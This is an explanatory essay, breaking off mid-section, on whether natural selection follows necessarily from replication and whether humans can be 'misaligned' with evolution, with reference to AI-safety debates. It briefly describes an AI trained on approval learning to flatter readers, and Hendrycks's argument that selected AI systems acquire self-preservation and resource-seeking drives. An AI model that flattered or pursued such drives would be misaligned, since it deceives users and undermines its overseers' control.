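# Natural selection as a consequence of replication, and whether misalignment applies to it

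## The claim and the argument behind it

Natural selection is the change in the make-up of a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more descendants than others. It comes up often in debates about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because it produced human intelligence, and some people in those debates hold that humans turned out "misaligned" with it. Others think this charge makes no sense. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this argument takes place, wrote of natural selection that "We can never be misaligned with it". The commenter reasoned that it happens because things that keep making copies of themselves become more numerous, and that it will go on whatever anyone does.

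The comment appears under *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue between Jacob Cannell and a pseudonymous opponent. The dialogue opens with the claim that humans evolved under pressure to spread their genes but do not try to spread them, and the comment responds to this claim. In an example quoted there from the alignment researcher Nate Soares, our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When their descendants became able to work out what eating and sex do for their genes, they did not adopt spreading their genes as a goal, and they invented condoms. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this much as hopefully uncontroversial, then addresses the obvious reply that many people care a great deal about having children.

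Not everyone agrees that humans fell short by evolution's standard. Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, the post that started the exchange, counts humans as a great success by that standard because there are so many of them. *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* also reaches a favourable conclusion, but on the grounds that selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, with or without genes, and that humans fit this rather well. The commenter rejects an assumption all of these writers share, that it is possible to be aligned or misaligned with selection.

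### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Selection is a necessary consequence of replication. Once things make copies of themselves, the better copiers become more common, and nobody has to arrange it. "Does selection follow from replication?" and "Experiments with simple replicators" test this step. "Is the claim true by definition?" asks whether it is safe only because it is empty.
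2. What merely happens has no aim. Rivers run downhill without wanting to reach the sea. "Does selection have an objective?" tests whether selection is like that.
3. Misalignment needs an aim that can be missed. "What misalignment requires" tests this.
4. So nothing can be misaligned with selection. "Are humans an example?" takes this conclusion to the case that started the dispute.
5. So the human case shows nothing about AI. "Evolution as an analogy for training AI" tests this last inference.

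The commenter stated only part of this argument. He or she made the claim about replication and concluded that misalignment is impossible, using the words "it's just what's happening" in place of the claim that selection has no aim. The commenter left out the premise about what misalignment needs, without which the conclusion does not follow, and also the step about AI. I include that step because people brought the human case into the debate as evidence about AI, and a reader who accepts that nothing can be misaligned with selection will naturally assume that this evidence no longer counts.

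Some steps of the argument can fail while others hold. If selection needs a condition beyond replication that is usually but not always present, the opening premise is false as stated, but selection could still be aimless. The move from "necessary" to "aimless" is also weaker than it looks. Everything a thermostat does follows from the physics of its parts, yet people still naturally say that a room is two degrees off the thermostat's setting, though that may be only because somebody chose the setting. The inference about AI can fail even if the earlier steps hold. Cannell's opponent in the dialogue came to agree that "misaligned with evolution" is a poor description of humans, but still thought that the human case is a warning.

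### The terms

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, the biologist Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as anything in the universe of which copies are made. Genes, RNA molecules and computer programs all fit this definition. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, the replicators are neural networks that copy themselves, sometimes with errors so severe that the copy no longer works as a network.

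Dawkins limited his claim about selection to replicators that are both "active", meaning that they affect their own chances of being copied, and "germ-line", meaning that their line of descent can go on indefinitely. The genes in a skin cell are not germ-line, because their copies end with the body. The forum comment states neither condition explicitly, though "keeps making itself" may be meant to cover both.

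Variation means that the members of a population differ. In Darwin's example, some wolves have longer legs than others. If all wolves were identical, their numbers could double every year without changing the make-up of the population, so replication would occur without selection.

Heredity means that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population. Biologists measure it as heritability, the slope of the line that predicts an offspring's trait from its parents'. If wolves whose legs are 4 cm longer than average have pups whose legs, once grown, are on average 2 cm longer, the slope is 0.5. If the pups' legs are on average no longer than the population's, whatever their parents' legs were like, the slope is zero, and the population's legs won't get longer even if long-legged wolves catch more prey and raise more young in every generation. The geneticist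 Richard Lewontin based the whole theory of natural selection on variation, heredity and the fact that different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

That further fact is a difference in fitness, a word with a long history of trouble. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, sort out the main uses. Absolute fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring that an individual produces over one full life cycle. Relative fitness compares types with one another, and one gets it by dividing each type's fitness by the population mean. For organisms that reproduce without sex, relative fitness gives the expected make-up of the next generation directly:

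new share = old share × (fitness of the type ÷ mean fitness)

In a simplified example, 100 long-legged and 100 short-legged wolves reproduce asexually and die after breeding. If each long-legged wolf leaves three surviving pups and each short-legged wolf leaves one, the mean is 2, the relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5, and the long-legged share rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If a hard winter instead cuts the averages to 0.9 and 0.3 pups, the mean is 0.6, but the relative fitnesses and the rise in the long-legged share are the same. The population, however, shrinks from 200 to 120, and the number of long-legged wolves falls from 100 to 90.

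This difference matters in practice to conservationists. *Seeing the forest for the trees*, which is about predicting how populations cope with changed environments, points out that a new genotype can spread through a local population while that population dwindles, because every genotype in it has low absolute fitness. The difference also matters for the forum comment, which explains selection by saying that there tends to be more of whatever makes itself. Selection raises a variant's share of the population, but the variant's numbers can rise or fall, and it can take over a population that is going extinct.

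Fitness is an expectation, and small populations often depart from expectations. Drift is change in a population's make-up due to chance rather than differences in fitness. The usual illustration is a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* traces it to the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky and to a model he took from Dubinin and Romaschoff. If half the balls are red and half blue, a thousand draws will almost always come out within a few percentage points of half and half. With four draws, there is a one in eight chance that all the balls have the same colour. If those four are the parents of the next generation, the other colour has disappeared even though it was no less fit. Picking out red balls on purpose is the equivalent of selection, because colour then affects which balls end up in the sample.

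Drift can also eliminate variants that have an advantage. Smith and colleagues describe a result from J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of mathematical genetics, about a single new mutation in a population of constant size. Its carriers leave an average of 1 + s surviving offspring, while other individuals leave an average of one. If s is small and offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the mutation escapes early extinction with a probability of about 2s. A mutation that increases offspring by 1 per cent is therefore lost about 98 per cent of the time.

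Counting only an individual's own offspring leaves out the genes it spreads by helping relatives, who carry many of the same ones. Sterile worker ants, for example, have no offspring at all. To cover such cases, William Hamilton defined inclusive fitness in 1964. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines it as an organism's personal fitness plus its effects on the fitness of every other organism in the population, each weighted by relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. In the simplest version of Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if b > c/r, where c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains and r is their relatedness. A gene for giving up one offspring to help a full sibling therefore spreads only if the sibling gains more than two. People in the AI debate usually write "inclusive genetic fitness", or IGF, and use it more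 loosely to mean success in spreading one's genes through one's own offspring and through relatives.

An objective function is a rule that scores every possible outcome, and whose score a search or training process pushes up. The dialogue about humans and evolution gives the example of a program that searches for computer chip layouts with low latency (little delay). The rule assigns each layout a number, and the program keeps the layouts with better numbers. An engineer wrote that rule, but nobody wrote one for wolves, and biologists disagree about whether natural selection behaves as if somebody had. The encyclopedia's article on altruism, citing Alan Grafen, describes natural selection as acting to maximise inclusive fitness. Smith and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that evolution by natural selection maximises fitness under any definition.

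Alignment, in this debate, is a term from AI research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole. If a developer wants a system that gives accurate answers but trains it on readers' approval, it may learn to flatter them. It is then misaligned with the developer's intention, though possibly well aligned with what some readers want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the literature contains many definitions, some of them incompatible. A common one covers the AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. Since researchers still know little about what goals today's systems have, if they have any, much current work uses a narrower definition,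 "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

These definitions differ over whether an AI's goals or only its behaviour must be aligned, but they all require a human intention, value or norm for it to be aligned with. Read literally, they support the commenter, because natural selection has no intentions. But people also use the word more loosely. Those who call humans misaligned with evolution presumably know that evolution intends nothing, and they still mean something by it. The argument depends more on what they mean, and whether the same word should be used for it, than on these definitions.

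### Misaligned with selection, or selection against a purpose

The commenter added that "We don't have to worry about it". This does not follow from the claim that humans cannot be misaligned with selection. That claim is about whether an organism, or anything else, can fall short of a goal of selection. Whether selection can work against what somebody wants is a separate question, and the answer does not depend on selection having a goal, because the goal at stake is the person's.

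HIV is a clear example from medicine. An infection produces billions of new virus particles every day, and many of the copies contain errors. As drjo explains in *It's only natural*, particles with even a slight resistance to a drug have an advantage when the patient takes it, and resistance can build up surprisingly fast. This selection "just happens" in exactly the commenter's sense, yet it works against the doctor's goal of eliminating the virus. Doctors worried about it a good deal, and their solution was to give several drugs in combination.

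Selection can also work against a trait that would benefit every member of a group. Vervet monkeys give alarm calls when they see a predator, which warns the others but draws attention to the caller. A group with many callers may well do better than a group with few. Within any one group, though, a monkey that keeps quiet benefits from the others' calls at less risk to itself, so selection inside the group favours silence unless something else, such as kinship between callers and hearers, outweighs that advantage. Many ecologists in the mid-twentieth century assumed that selection favoured whatever was good for the species, until the biologists G. C. Williams and John Maynard Smith discredited that assumption in the 1960s.

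Dan Hendrycks raises the same worry about AI. He argues that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and develop drives to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources. Boudry and Friederich examine his argument in *The Selfish Machine?*, and the section "When AI systems are themselves copied and selected" discusses whether he is right. The argument requires that copies differ, that some spread better than others, and that people would have preferred the ones that spread less well. It does not require selection to have an aim or anyone to be misaligned with selection.

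## Does selection follow from replication?

Suppose ten individuals reproduce asexually, and each leaves exactly three offspring of its own kind and then dies. There are 30 after one generation, 90 after two and 21,870 after seven. If they are all alike, this is growth without selection, as with the identical wolves in the previous section.

If we now add ten individuals of a second type, which leave four offspring each, then after one generation there are 40 of the faster type and 30 of the slower, and the faster type's share has risen from 50 to 57 per cent. Each generation multiplies the ratio of fast to slow by 4/3, so after seven generations it is (4/3)⁷, or about 7.5 to 1. The faster type then has 163,840 members, about 88 per cent of the population. The slower type has 21,870, as many as it would have had alone. Both types keep making more of themselves, which is all the forum comment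 mentions, but their shares change because one does it faster.

The result also depends on heredity, as it did for the wolves' legs. If every newborn had an even chance of being fast or slow, regardless of its parent, about half of each generation would be fast no matter how many more offspring the fast ones left.

### Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin's three conditions are the best-known statement of what natural selection requires, but he worded them differently over time. In his 1970 version, individuals in a population differ in body and behaviour, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations. The last condition means that fitness itself is heritable. In 1978 and later versions, he instead required the varying trait to be heritable.

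In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) shows why the change matters. Suppose height is heritable and tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones in one generation, but height makes no difference to reproduction in the next. The population still becomes taller because height is heritable, even though fitness is not.

*Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter from a philosophy of biology textbook, quotes Lewontin as calling the three conditions in the later version "necessary as well as sufficient". Mark Ridley's textbook *Evolution* goes further and presents natural selection as a logical argument with four premises: entities reproduce, offspring tend to resemble their parents, individuals vary, and individuals with some heritable characters have higher fitness than individuals with others. Ridley writes that natural selection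 "automatically results" if all four hold and does not occur if any one fails.

"Automatically" is close to what the forum commenter had in mind, but Ridley's conclusion depends on four premises, and reproduction is only one of them. The statement that "the better copiers" become more common, in the first step of the misalignment argument above, assumes the other three. There are better copiers only if the copiers differ, and they keep becoming more common only if their copies are also good copiers.

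### The Price equation

Some algebra makes it easier to see whether Ridley's four premises guarantee the conclusion. For this, biologists use an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s, which can be derived in a few lines.

Give each parent i a number zᵢ for the trait of interest, such as its height. It leaves Wᵢ offspring, and their average trait value is z′ᵢ. Its relative fitness wᵢ is Wᵢ divided by the population's average number of offspring. Write E( ) for an average over all parents. A parent with twice as many offspring counts twice in the next generation, so the average trait value among the offspring is

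E(w z′)

Now write each parent's offspring average as the parent's own value plus a difference, z′ = z + Δz. The offspring generation's average becomes E(w z) + E(w Δz). Subtract the parents' average, E(z), to get the change from one generation to the next:

change in the mean = E(w z) − E(z) + E(w Δz)

Relative fitness always averages 1, so E(z) is the same as E(w)E(z). And E(w z) − E(w)E(z) is by definition the covariance of w and z, a measure of how far the two go up and down together. This gives the Price equation:

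change in the mean = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance is positive if individuals with high values of the trait tend to leave more offspring, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no overall tendency. The other term is the average difference between offspring and their parents, with more weight given to parents with more offspring. The biologist Steven Frank calls the two terms the selection bias and the transmission bias. The equation is an accounting identity that holds for any population in which offspring can be matched to their parents. Its derivation doesn't assume genes, exact copying or asexual reproduction.

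In the example with three and four offspring, let z be 1 for the faster type and 0 for the slower, so that the mean of z is the faster type's share. The average number of offspring is 3.5, so the relative fitnesses are 4/3.5 = 1.143 and 3/3.5 = 0.857. Half the parents are fast, so E(w z) is half of 1.143, or 0.571, and the covariance is 0.571 − 0.5 = 0.071. Offspring are exactly like their parents, so the transmission term is zero. The equation gives a rise of 0.071 in the first generation, the same 7 percentage points as the head count.

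If copying errors make one in eight of the faster type's offspring revert to the slower type, while the slower type breeds true, the ten fast parents still have 40 offspring, but five of these are slow. Together with the slow parents' 30, that makes 35 slow offspring and 35 fast ones. The faster type's share therefore stays at 50 per cent in this generation and every later one.

All of Lewontin's conditions hold here. The population varies, and the faster type leaves a third more offspring. Heredity is also strong. 87.5 per cent of a fast parent's offspring are fast and none of a slow parent's are, so the slope of offspring on parent is 0.875, far higher than for the wolves' legs in the previous section. Yet the population does not change, because the transmission term is now −0.071 and exactly cancels the covariance.

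Starting the faster type at 50 per cent makes the cancellation exact from the first generation, but its share also settles there from other starting points. If it starts out rare, it increases to 50 per cent and stops, and if it starts at 90 per cent, it declines to 50. In general, if a fraction u of the faster type's offspring revert, its share settles at 1 − 4u. With 1 per cent reverting, that is 96 per cent. With 25 per cent or more reverting, the faster type disappears, although each of its members still leaves more offspring than any member of the slower type.

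One could fairly reply that selection is at work in this population and that something else is undoing its effect. If both types had left equally many offspring, reversion alone would have cut the faster type's share from 50 to 43.75 per cent, so its extra offspring made a difference of 6.25 points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Samir Okasha holds that a population in which transmission bias exactly offsets selection is undergoing natural selection without evolving. Darwin also used his theory to explain why some things stay the same. He argued that some plant species keep two forms of flower because having two promotes crossing between different plants.

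Whether to call this selection without change or no selection is partly a choice of words. But the forum commenter makes a claim about the outcome, that there tends to be *more* of whatever makes itself. In this population, the faster type never gains a larger share.

### Where the conditions and the outcome come apart

Godfrey-Smith discusses biased inheritance of this kind, among other problems, in his 2007 paper. He takes it from Robert Brandon's example in which wealthy people have more children and wealth runs in families, but children tend to end up somewhat poorer than their parents. In Godfrey-Smith's version of Brandon's numbers, wealth has a heritability of 0.74 and the twelve individuals differ clearly in fitness, but their offspring have exactly the same distribution of wealth as they had.

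In another of his cases, heritability is high in the population as a whole but fails in the parent with the most offspring. There are six parents. Three are short (height 1) and leave one short offspring each. Two are tall (height 2) and leave one tall offspring each. The last is also tall and leaves seven offspring, four tall and three short. Tall parents have taller offspring on average than short parents, and three times as many. But the average height is 1.5 in both generations, because the tall parent with the large family does not breed true.

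Godfrey-Smith thinks a reasonable response is to measure heritability with more weight on the parents who have more offspring. In this example that lowers the slope from about 0.86 to 0.67, which is closer to the truth but still well above zero. A bias like Brandon's remains, since tall parents have some short offspring and short parents have no tall ones. Lewontin's conditions are also attractive because one can check heredity and fitness separately, but a heritability that depends on who reproduces is no longer separate from fitness.

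The case of the favoured heterozygote is harder to dismiss as contrived, because it doesn't need a bias of exactly the right size. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, A and a. Individuals with two copies of A are tall, those with two copies of a are short, and those with one of each, the heterozygotes, are of medium height. Medium individuals leave twice as many offspring as the others, mating is random, and the two versions are equally common. A quarter of newborns are then tall, half medium and a quarter short. Together, the tall and short individuals pass on as many copies of A as of a, and so do the medium ones. The two versions therefore stay equally common, and the next generation has the same proportions of tall, medium and short newborns. Height varies, it makes a large difference to reproduction, and tall parents have taller offspring than short parents do, yet the distribution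 of heights among newborns stays the same from one generation to the next.

Lewontin's older version handles this case better because it requires fitness to be heritable. Fitness is not heritable here, since half of every parent's offspring are of medium height, whatever the parent's height. But Godfrey-Smith also describes an asexual variant in which medium parents produce some short and some tall offspring, while short and tall parents breed true. In that variant fitness is also heritable, yet the population still does not change.

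The problem disappears if one counts copies of genes rather than individuals, because A and a are then copied at the same average rate and neither should be expected to spread. This helps those who want to state the theory in terms of replicators, but someone who sees that one sort of individual reproduces more and that offspring resemble their parents still can't conclude that this sort must be increasing.

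So far the conditions have held without producing a change, but a change can also happen when they don't all hold. Imagine two types of cell that reproduce by splitting in two, type A every day and type B every second day. Every cell has exactly two offspring, so if fitness is the number of offspring, the two types are equally fit. But after six days, ten cells of each type become 640 of type A and 80 of type B, and type A goes from half the population to 89 per cent.

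This looks easy to fix by measuring fitness as a rate of growth. There is a standard way to calculate it. If l(x) is the chance of surviving to age x and m(x) is the number of offspring produced at that age, a type's numbers eventually grow by a factor λ per day, where λ solves

1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x)

with the sum running over all ages x. Type A has its two offspring at the age of one day, which gives 1 = 2/λ and so λ = 2. Type B has them at two days, which gives 1 = 2/λ² and λ = √2, about 1.41. The difference in λ correctly predicts that A takes over. But the method assumes that reproduction is asexual, that the survival and birth schedules stay fixed as the population grows and that the mix of ages has settled down. In a sexual population with overlapping generations, such as the human one, Godfrey-Smith cites the standard survey by Brian Charlesworth for the conclusion that no single number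 can serve as a genotype's fitness when selection may be of any strength.

### A recipe and a description

Godfrey-Smith concludes from these cases that people have been trying to use one formula for two purposes. They use it as a recipe, which lists the conditions that produce a change, and as a description of which changes that occur are cases of natural selection. He compares this to the difference between the conditions for becoming pregnant and the conditions for being pregnant.

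He describes evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to variation that makes individuals reproduce at different rates and that their offspring inherit. This description covers the cells with different splitting times, and it makes no prediction, so a population that doesn't change is no counterexample to it. His recipe does predict change, but only for populations with separate generations. It requires that the trait vary, that it covary with the number of offspring, partly because it affects that number, and that offspring inherit it without a bias in either direction. The covariance requirement excludes the case of the favoured heterozygote, since tall and short individuals there do equally badly and height has no overall association with fitness. The requirement of unbiased inheritance excludes Brandon's example and the case of the reverting offspring.

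No wording can do both jobs, in his view, because a recipe gets its predictive power from simplifications that many real populations don't fit. I think this is right, and it bears directly on the word "necessary" in the argument's first step. Selection can look like a logical necessity if one reads a description as though it were a recipe. The description says that *when* inherited variation changes a population by affecting reproduction, that is natural selection. This is safe to assert of any population whatever, but it does not tell us that the change will come. ("Is the claim true by definition?" takes up the related worry that fitness itself has a circular definition.)

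### From "will" to "probably will"

In the examples so far, each fast individual left exactly four offspring, but the number a real organism leaves depends partly on chance. Suppose the ten fast and ten slow parents again have offspring that are exact copies, but there is food for only 20 of the 70 offspring, and these survive at random. On average, 11.4 of the survivors will be fast. But in about 15 per cent of cases fewer than ten will be, so the faster type's share of the population will fall. In about another 16 per cent exactly ten will be, and its share will stay the same. These random changes are called drift, and they matter less in larger populations. With 7,000 offspring and 2,000 survivors, the faster type's share almost never falls in a single generation. Because of drift, a careful statement of the principle has to include the word "probably".

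*Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a principle from Alexander Rosenberg and D. M. Kaplan that applies to anything that reproduces: if x is fitter than y in some environment, then probably there is some future generation after which x has more descendants than y. The word "probably" makes fitness a tendency, in the way that a fair coin tends to land heads half the time even if it lands tails five times in a row. Some biologists distrust such tendencies and prefer to speak only of the offspring that organisms actually had. They can still believe in natural selection, since they too agree that some heritable traits help their bearers reproduce and often become more common for that reason.

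Okasha suggests separating selection from drift within the Price equation, by splitting each individual's number of offspring into its expected value and a deviation. Godfrey-Smith objects that an outcome can match the expectation by accident. A fast individual that would normally leave four offspring because it digests its food well might, in a year of floods, leave four through luck. Because a match doesn't show how the outcome came about, Godfrey-Smith specifies in his description that the variation *causes* different rates of reproduction.

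The same requirement rules out traits that only accompany the one being selected for. If every member of the faster type also happens to be red, redness will go from 50 to 88 per cent in seven generations, and reds will leave more offspring in every one of them. But redness does not cause this, so the selection is for fast reproduction and not for being red. Changes in frequency alone cannot distinguish the two.

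### Are replicators needed at all?

The forum comment's focus on things that copy themselves follows a tradition that goes back to Richard Dawkins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, Dawkins considers replicators indispensable to evolution by natural selection. His definition doesn't specify how accurate the copies must be. The philosopher David Hull defined a replicator more specifically, as something that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications. Hull added the interactor, whose interactions with its environment determine which replicators get copied more. In human evolution, genes are the replicators and human beings are, for the most part, the interactors.

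Godfrey-Smith objects that selection does not need copying in this sense. It needs offspring to be more like their parents than like other members of the population. This requirement is relative, so any level of accuracy short of perfection will be enough in some circumstances and too little in others. The reversion example supports him. If half of the faster type's offspring revert, a type that leaves four offspring dwindles towards zero against one that leaves three, but a type that leaves ten would persist at about 29 per cent of the population.

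Sexual reproduction is a further difficulty, because the children of two tall parents tend to be tall though no one has copied either parent. Defenders of replicators answer that the parents' genes were copied, which is generally true for organisms on Earth. But this doesn't show that selection requires copying, since Lewontin's conditions could still hold if offspring resembled their parents through some mechanism that copied nothing. *Evolution and Natural Selection* concludes that replicators are one possible mechanism of inheritance and that Hull's division into two roles is unnecessary, because one kind of thing is enough if it varies, inherits traits and differs in reproductive success.

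Dawkins's restriction to germ-line replicators also seems too strict. When an immune cell happens to make antibodies that bind to an invader, the body makes that cell multiply at the expense of others. This looks very much like selection, although all these cells will die with the body. *Replication without replicators* tries to save the general idea by weakening it, so that replication copies a property rather than an entity. A child can then replicate its mother's height without being a copy of her. This change meets much of the objection, but it also brings replication much closer to the plain heredity that Lewontin asked for.

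A more radical proposal is that selection doesn't require parents at all. In the simplest case, a disease kills five of ten type-B individuals and none of ten type-A ones, so type A rises from half to two thirds of the population although nobody reproduces. Godfrey-Smith prefers not to call this evolution by natural selection, because culling is only part of the full process, but he admits that the boundary is vague. Frédéric Bouchard's example is the quaking aspen, which sends up new trunks from its roots, so that what looks like a forest can be a single organism. The largest such grove is thought to cover more than 100 acres. It does well over thousands of years by growing and surviving, without needing to produce many offspring.

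François Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, accepts that survival alone can change a population's make-up, and asks what more is needed to produce new adaptations. A population that only loses members will usually die out before anything complicated can evolve. He therefore distinguishes a minimal form of natural selection from a full one. The minimal form needs variation that leads to differences in fitness, and what he calls memory, meaning that the population's later make-up depends on its earlier make-up. The full form also needs regeneration, a process that maintains the population's size. Reproduction normally supplies both memory and regeneration, but Papale thinks other processes could too.

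The idea comes from Mathieu Charbonneau's *Populations without Reproduction* (2014), which illustrates it with a machine that makes bacteria. The machine exposes them to a poison, counts the survivors of each type and builds a new batch in the same proportions. Resistant types become more common from batch to batch, though no bacterium has a parent.

Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, are not persuaded. They compare the bacteria to a swimmer with people underwater controlling her every movement. Even an excellent performance would not show that she can swim. They also find no convincing case in nature. Prions are misfolded proteins that make normal proteins misfold in the same way. Charbonneau argued that new prions have no parents, because the cell produces the protein and the existing prion only gives it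 its shape. Zhang and Li reply that passing on the shape is what makes one prion the parent of another. In some fish, steroids that one generation releases into the water influence the sex ratio of the next, so no single fish determines the outcome. But each young fish still has parents, from whom it inherited the capacity to respond to steroids.

They also argue that Papale's memory condition excludes ordinary selection. On his definition, memory is stronger when a population's successive states are more similar. If black individuals have three offspring each and white ones have one, a population that starts out 50 per cent black becomes 75 per cent black in one generation. That is a large change, so it counts as weak memory. This is a good objection to his wording, but he could probably fix the wording by asking whether the new make-up reflects which individuals did well, rather than whether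 it resembles the old one.

Whoever is right about the machine, reproduction helps evolution as we know it produce complicated traits. Selection can spread a trait only once the trait exists, and complicated traits need many mutations. *Evolution and Natural Selection* gives the example of a genetic background that is one mutation short of an eye. If only a few individuals have that background, the missing mutation will almost certainly occur in someone else. If selection has increased those few to a million, the mutation could occur in any of them and complete the eye. Absolute numbers therefore matter as well as shares, and a process that only removed the less fit would not increase those numbers.

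### The conditional that is true

Replication guarantees selection if the assumptions are strong enough. Suppose that a population contains more than one type, that all individuals reproduce asexually and make exact copies of themselves, that they live equally long and reproduce at the same time, and that nobody enters or leaves. If the members of one type then leave more offspring than the members of another, the make-up of the population must change, and the type whose members leave the most offspring must gain share. This restates the previous section's rule for the new share of a type. To that extent, the forum commenter is right that no one has to arrange for selection to happen.

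In real populations, a trait will probably become more common if it causes its carriers to leave more descendants and if offspring tend to inherit it, with no bias in inheritance strong enough to cancel the advantage. This prediction is more reliable in larger populations. Replication alone implies only that there will be more copies, provided enough of them survive.

The commenter could answer that the additional conditions follow almost automatically from replication. No physical process copies perfectly, so variants will appear sooner or later, and some of them will happen to copy faster. I think this is a good answer, and it probably explains why the short version of the claim sounds obvious. Without copying errors, the faster type in the example would approach 100 per cent of the population, which would keep growing but leave selection almost no variation to act on. But errors also weaken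 heredity, and we have seen that a type with a one-third advantage fails to spread if too many of its offspring revert. The answer therefore works only for replicators whose errors are frequent enough to produce faster copiers but rare enough for those copiers to keep their advantage. We have to find out by experiment whether simple replicators meet that requirement.

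## Experiments with simple replicators

The RNA of Qβ, a small virus that infects bacteria, meets that requirement in a test tube if supplied with the enzyme that copies it. Qβ carries its genes on a single strand of RNA. The enzyme, Qβ replicase, uses an existing strand as a template to build new strands from nucleotides, the four chemical units of RNA. In the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman's group at the University of Illinois purified this enzyme and mixed it with nucleotides and viral RNA. Inside a bacterium, the RNA also has to encode the virus's proteins, but in the tube it didn't need to, so a strand could leave descendants just by being a good template.

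### Virus RNA in a test tube

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, let the first reaction run for 20 minutes, moved 8 per cent of the mixture to a tube of fresh enzyme and nucleotides, and repeated this until they had run 75 reactions. Any kind of RNA that multiplied less than 12.5-fold between transfers therefore became scarcer from tube to tube. They also cut the reaction time in stages from 20 minutes to 5, to favour the strands that the enzyme finished copying first. The 75 reactions took less than 14 hours in total.

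None of the RNA made after the fourth transfer could produce virus. By the 74th, the strands had lost 83 per cent of their length. *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (Levisohn and Spiegelman, 1969) gives the sizes as 3,600 nucleotides at the start and 550 at the end. (*Viruses and Evolution*, a later account, gives a final length of 218, which does not match the original papers.) The enzyme now produced RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight, and each strand needed only 17 per cent as much material, so new strands appeared about 15 times as fast. Shortening alone would explain only a sixfold increase. Mills and colleagues concluded that the enzyme also worked more efficiently with the new strands.

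Losing a part helped a strand replicate only if the enzyme could still copy what remained. The enzyme does not complete copies of random fragments of Qβ RNA. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final strands had lost all three original genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme binds.

*The fundamental units, processes and patterns of evolution* calls these experiments the first direct proof that evolution by drift and selection is "a simple and necessary consequence of error-prone replication". That is close to the forum commenter's claim, and the experiments show that selection needs neither cells nor organisms. But they relied on an enzyme, Qβ replicase, that had evolved to copy thousands of nucleotides with few errors. This enzyme is also unusual. *In vitro characterisation of the MS2 RNA polymerase complex* reports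 that it makes short, rapidly multiplying RNAs even without an added template, while the replicase of another virus, MS2, made none in the same 75-minute test.

Selection could also favour strands for reasons other than shortness. Levisohn and Spiegelman cut the supply of one nucleotide to 2 per cent of the normal level, and then to 1 per cent, over a long series of transfers. At 1 per cent, strands from this series doubled in number every 1.16 minutes, while a fast strand from a separate series with a full supply took 1.81 minutes. The two strands were about equally long and contained the four nucleotides in nearly the same proportions. In another series, they added a defective nucleotide that slows copying, and the doubling time in its presence fell from 4.1 minutes to 2.0. Without it, the old and new strands both doubled in 1.0 minute, so the resistance gave no advantage under ordinary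 conditions. The experimenters chose the conditions in each series but did not pick out any molecules.

### Parasites

Spiegelman's strands could lose the replicase gene and still be copied because the experimenters kept adding replicase. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, used an RNA that has to supply its own replicase. It carries the gene for the main part of Qβ replicase, and the mixture contains the protein-making machinery of the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes the enzyme from that gene. They kept the mixture in microscopic water droplets in oil. In each round they left the droplets at 37 °C for five hours, diluted them fivefold with fresh ones and stirred hard, so that droplets merged and split. They started from a single type of RNA and ran 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours of copying, including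 the rounds from earlier studies.

Copying errors produced strands that had lost the replicase gene but kept the ends that replicase binds. In the later rounds, most of these had about 500 nucleotides, compared with about 2,000 for a full strand. They are parasites because they multiply only with replicase encoded by a full strand, the host. In Spiegelman's tubes, strands without genes took over. In this experiment, a droplet that contains only parasites produces no replicase, so copying stops. Mizuuchi and colleagues suggest that dividing the population into droplets kept the parasites from taking it over.

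The original RNA diversified into three lineages of hosts and two of parasites. Until about round 190, host lineages rose from undetectable levels to almost 100 per cent of all hosts and fell back again, but in the last 50 rounds all five lineages persisted together. By then one host's replicase copied all five types. One parasite multiplied only with that replicase, while the other could use any host's. Two further runs, which branched off from the main one after about 75 rounds, also ended with several hosts and parasites, though with different mutations.

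How fast each of these RNAs multiplies depends on which others are present, so it is hard to say which is the best copier. When Mizuuchi and colleagues put the five types together in a new series of transfers, four persisted for at least 22 rounds and one host disappeared, perhaps because it depended on another RNA that they had not isolated. In simulations, removing any one of the surviving four tended to make at least one other go extinct. Parasites may help such networks grow. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* found that a host and a parasite can persist together under a wider range of conditions than two hosts can.

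Parasites also appeared among computer programs. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray describes Tierra, a simulated computer on which programs compete for memory and processor time. He wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions and placed it in a memory with room for about 60,000. Every program got a small slice of processor time in turn, and occasional errors altered them. Ray gave Tierra no rule for scoring programs.

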